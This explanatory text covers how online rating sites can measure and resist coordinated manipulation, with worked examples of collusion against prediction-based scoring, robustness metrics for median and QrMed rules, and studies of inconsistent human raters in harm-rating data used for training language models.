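Bayesian truth serum, proposed by Drazen Prelec in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no, but on average they predicted 75% and 25%. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer because 40% chose it and only 25% were expected to, perhaps because those who chose it knew something they knew most others didn't. Prelec's version needs an unlimited number of raters to guarantee an honest equilibrium, but later versions can work with as few as three.

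The same comparison can also help a site choose an answer. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 responses from 1,152 people who ranked countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. One test combined full rankings of four items each into a ranking of 50 items. Using predictions as well as votes raised the correlation with the true order from 0.13 to 0.54 under Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins. Participants had no stake in the result, so this is good evidence that predictions help when honest raters don't know the answer, but it doesn't test manipulation.

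A coalition can exploit the method. In the earlier example of an item with 60 ratings, the 30 honest raters might report +1 and predict that 40% of people will report −1, while the 30 colluders report −1 but predict that nobody will. The average prediction for −1 is 20% and the actual figure is 50%, so −1 is surprisingly popular and wins. Paying raters for accurate predictions would make this costly, but someone who cares more about the item than the payment would do it anyway.

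### Measuring resistance

A site can measure how easily its scores change without knowing which ones are right. Four measurements cover the main dangers.

1. Find the largest shift one rater can cause. Remove each existing rater in turn and recompute every score, then add a new rater who reports whatever does the most damage. Removal shows how much influence people have had, while addition shows how much a newcomer could have.
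2. For each item, count the extra ratings needed to change its status, for instance from hidden to promoted.
3. Add simulated attackers to real ratings, rerun the complete scoring system and record which items change status.
4. Estimate the share of good items that the system hides, both with and without an attack.

The next table applies the first two measurements to a site that promotes items with a score of at least 0.5. Ratings lie between −1 and 1, every rater has weight 1, QrMed uses L = 0.1, and the median takes the value nearest zero in a tie. The "shift" columns give the largest effect of one extra rating.

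| Existing ratings | Median | Shift | Ratings to flip | QrMed | Shift | Ratings to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twenty 1s | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| seven 1s | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3 |
| one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| eleven 1s and ten −1s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |

The median promotes all four items, but one hostile rating can demote either of the last two. QrMed promotes only the first two, and promoting either of the last two takes four supporters. However, the first two are easier to demote under QrMed than under the median. A site that measured only the largest shift would miss this weakness.

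Averages can also hide items that are easy to manipulate. If an attacker needs 50 extra ratings for half of all items and only one for the other half, the average is 25.5. A site should report separate figures for its easiest targets and its most important items and, where possible, estimate how many accounts and how much money an attacker would need. For complicated aggregation rules, finding the smallest successful attack is a hard search problem. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that an item is safe, although finding an attack that works with eight ratings does prove that eight are enough.

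#### Simulating an attack on real data

For the third measurement, the tester takes all ratings up to some date, chooses targets, and gives the attackers a realistic number of accounts. The rerun should include account weights, filters and any delays, because an attacker may be able to use these against honest raters. The tester should try both promoting and suppressing the targets, and include attackers who rate honestly for months before lying about a few items.

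Adding 1,000 ratings of any kind will change the results for some borderline items, so as a control, the tester should also add 1,000 ordinary ratings to the same items and compare the two runs. Real data preserves the uneven activity and clusters of opinion that simulations often leave out, but it may also contain earlier manipulation, which would count as normal in the test. The test also misses how real people would react to an attack, for example by rating a bad item that suddenly appeared in their feed.

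#### Checking that good items get through

The first three measurements favor a rule whose scores never change, so a site that gave every item a score of 5 would get a perfect result on all three. The fourth measurement is therefore necessary, although it is the hardest to carry out because someone has to decide which items are good.

One way to test resistance without a true score is to audit a random sample of items. If auditors find 100 good items and the site hides 30 of them, the true share of good items it hides is probably between 21% and 39%. If it hides none of the 100, the share could still be as high as 3%. Another way is to take items that earned a stable, high score from hundreds of raters, keep ten randomly chosen ratings for each, and count how many items the site would still show. This needs no auditors, but it treats the crowd's final score as correct. It also leaves out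 good items that never attracted many ratings, including any that manipulators buried early.

### What a synthetic true score can show

Many papers test a rule by inventing true scores, simulating honest and dishonest raters, and measuring the correlation between the rule's output and the invented scores. Suppose a simulation has 100 items and 60 raters. 31 honest raters report the true scores, and the other 29 report the same numbers with the opposite sign. The median rating of each item is its true score, so the correlation is +1.

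If the same ratings came instead from 29 honest raters and 31 who had colluded, the median would be the same, but its correlation with the truth would be −1. The first result looked perfect because the researcher had decided that the larger block was honest, and the median relies on the same assumption.

The same applies to assumptions about how honest people rate, such as the linear differences in scale built into Mehestan's simulation. A high correlation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

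Such simulations are still useful because a method that fails on data built to suit it has a serious problem or a bug. They can also show how many ratings the method needs under good conditions. Researchers learn more when they deliberately break the method's assumptions, for example with curved rating scales, several dimensions of disagreement or attackers who know the algorithm, and when they test each method on data designed for its rivals.

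### Raters who disagree with themselves

A site can get some evidence about its ratings without a true score by repeating questions. If a rater scores the same answer 10 points one day and 100 the next, at least one of those ratings is a poor guide to their views.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that people rated equivalent content inconsistently in data used to study the training of language models. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

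The researchers then tested whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. They measured each rater's consistency by dividing the variance of that person's ratings within a theme by the variance within random groups of their ratings. A low ratio means the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so inconsistency wasn't random noise that would cancel out.

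Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The two counts together make 18.7%, so the reported figure appears to be their sum. Even 11.3% is a lot for a step that many teams treat as routine cleaning, though splitting the raters in half at random would also flip some borderline prompts.

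The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency. Raters can have good reason to vary their ratings within a theme, such as giving 10 to a mild question about computer security and 90 to a request to break into a bank. Repeating questions avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, and estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A company with hired raters can easily afford that, but on Tournesol, 15 to 20 repeats would use up nearly all of an average user's comparisons.

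Consistency is no proof of honesty either. A saboteur who gives the same video 0 every time passes the test perfectly.

### Dissenters and manipulators

Sites that drop unusual raters may silence honest minorities. For example, a minority on Community Notes might honestly disagree with the outcome on 40% of notes. Its members would match the outcome only 60% of the time, below X's two-thirds cutoff, so the filter would remove them all. A manipulator who votes with the majority on 95 of 100 notes and lies about the other five would stay, because at least 95% of their ratings would match the outcome. With the minority gone, the remaining raters would agree more often, which would make the filter look successful.

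People who favour filtering can cite Ghafouri and colleagues' repeated questions as evidence that some disagreement is noise. Giving that noise equal weight doesn't respect anyone's values. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so removing inconsistent raters needn't remove a particular social group.

PluriHarms itself offers evidence for keeping dissenters. It found that raters' traits, such as education and experience of toxic behaviour, together with the content of the prompts, helped explain systematic disagreement about harm. Although they left considerable room for improvement, models tailored to individual raters also predicted those raters' judgments significantly better, which wouldn't happen if disagreement were only noise.

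These findings are compatible because one concerns raters who contradict themselves and the other concerns disagreement between raters. Using disagreement with the majority to test for inconsistency or dishonesty is a mistake. But inconsistent raters in this dataset were also more permissive, so filtering them out can shift the result toward one side even if the filter never compares raters with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

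PluriHarms doesn't settle the question of manipulation either, because predictable disagreement doesn't prove good faith. A coalition that always defends one company is as predictable as a community with sincere beliefs. A site can measure how its filter affects different groups by recruiting people whose identity it has checked, from several political or cultural groups, and recording how often the filter flags each group. If it flags 1% of one group and 10% of another, the operators know they are losing a larger share of the second group's opinions. They can then require evidence of coordination before removing anyone, and give doubtful accounts less weight in the meantime.
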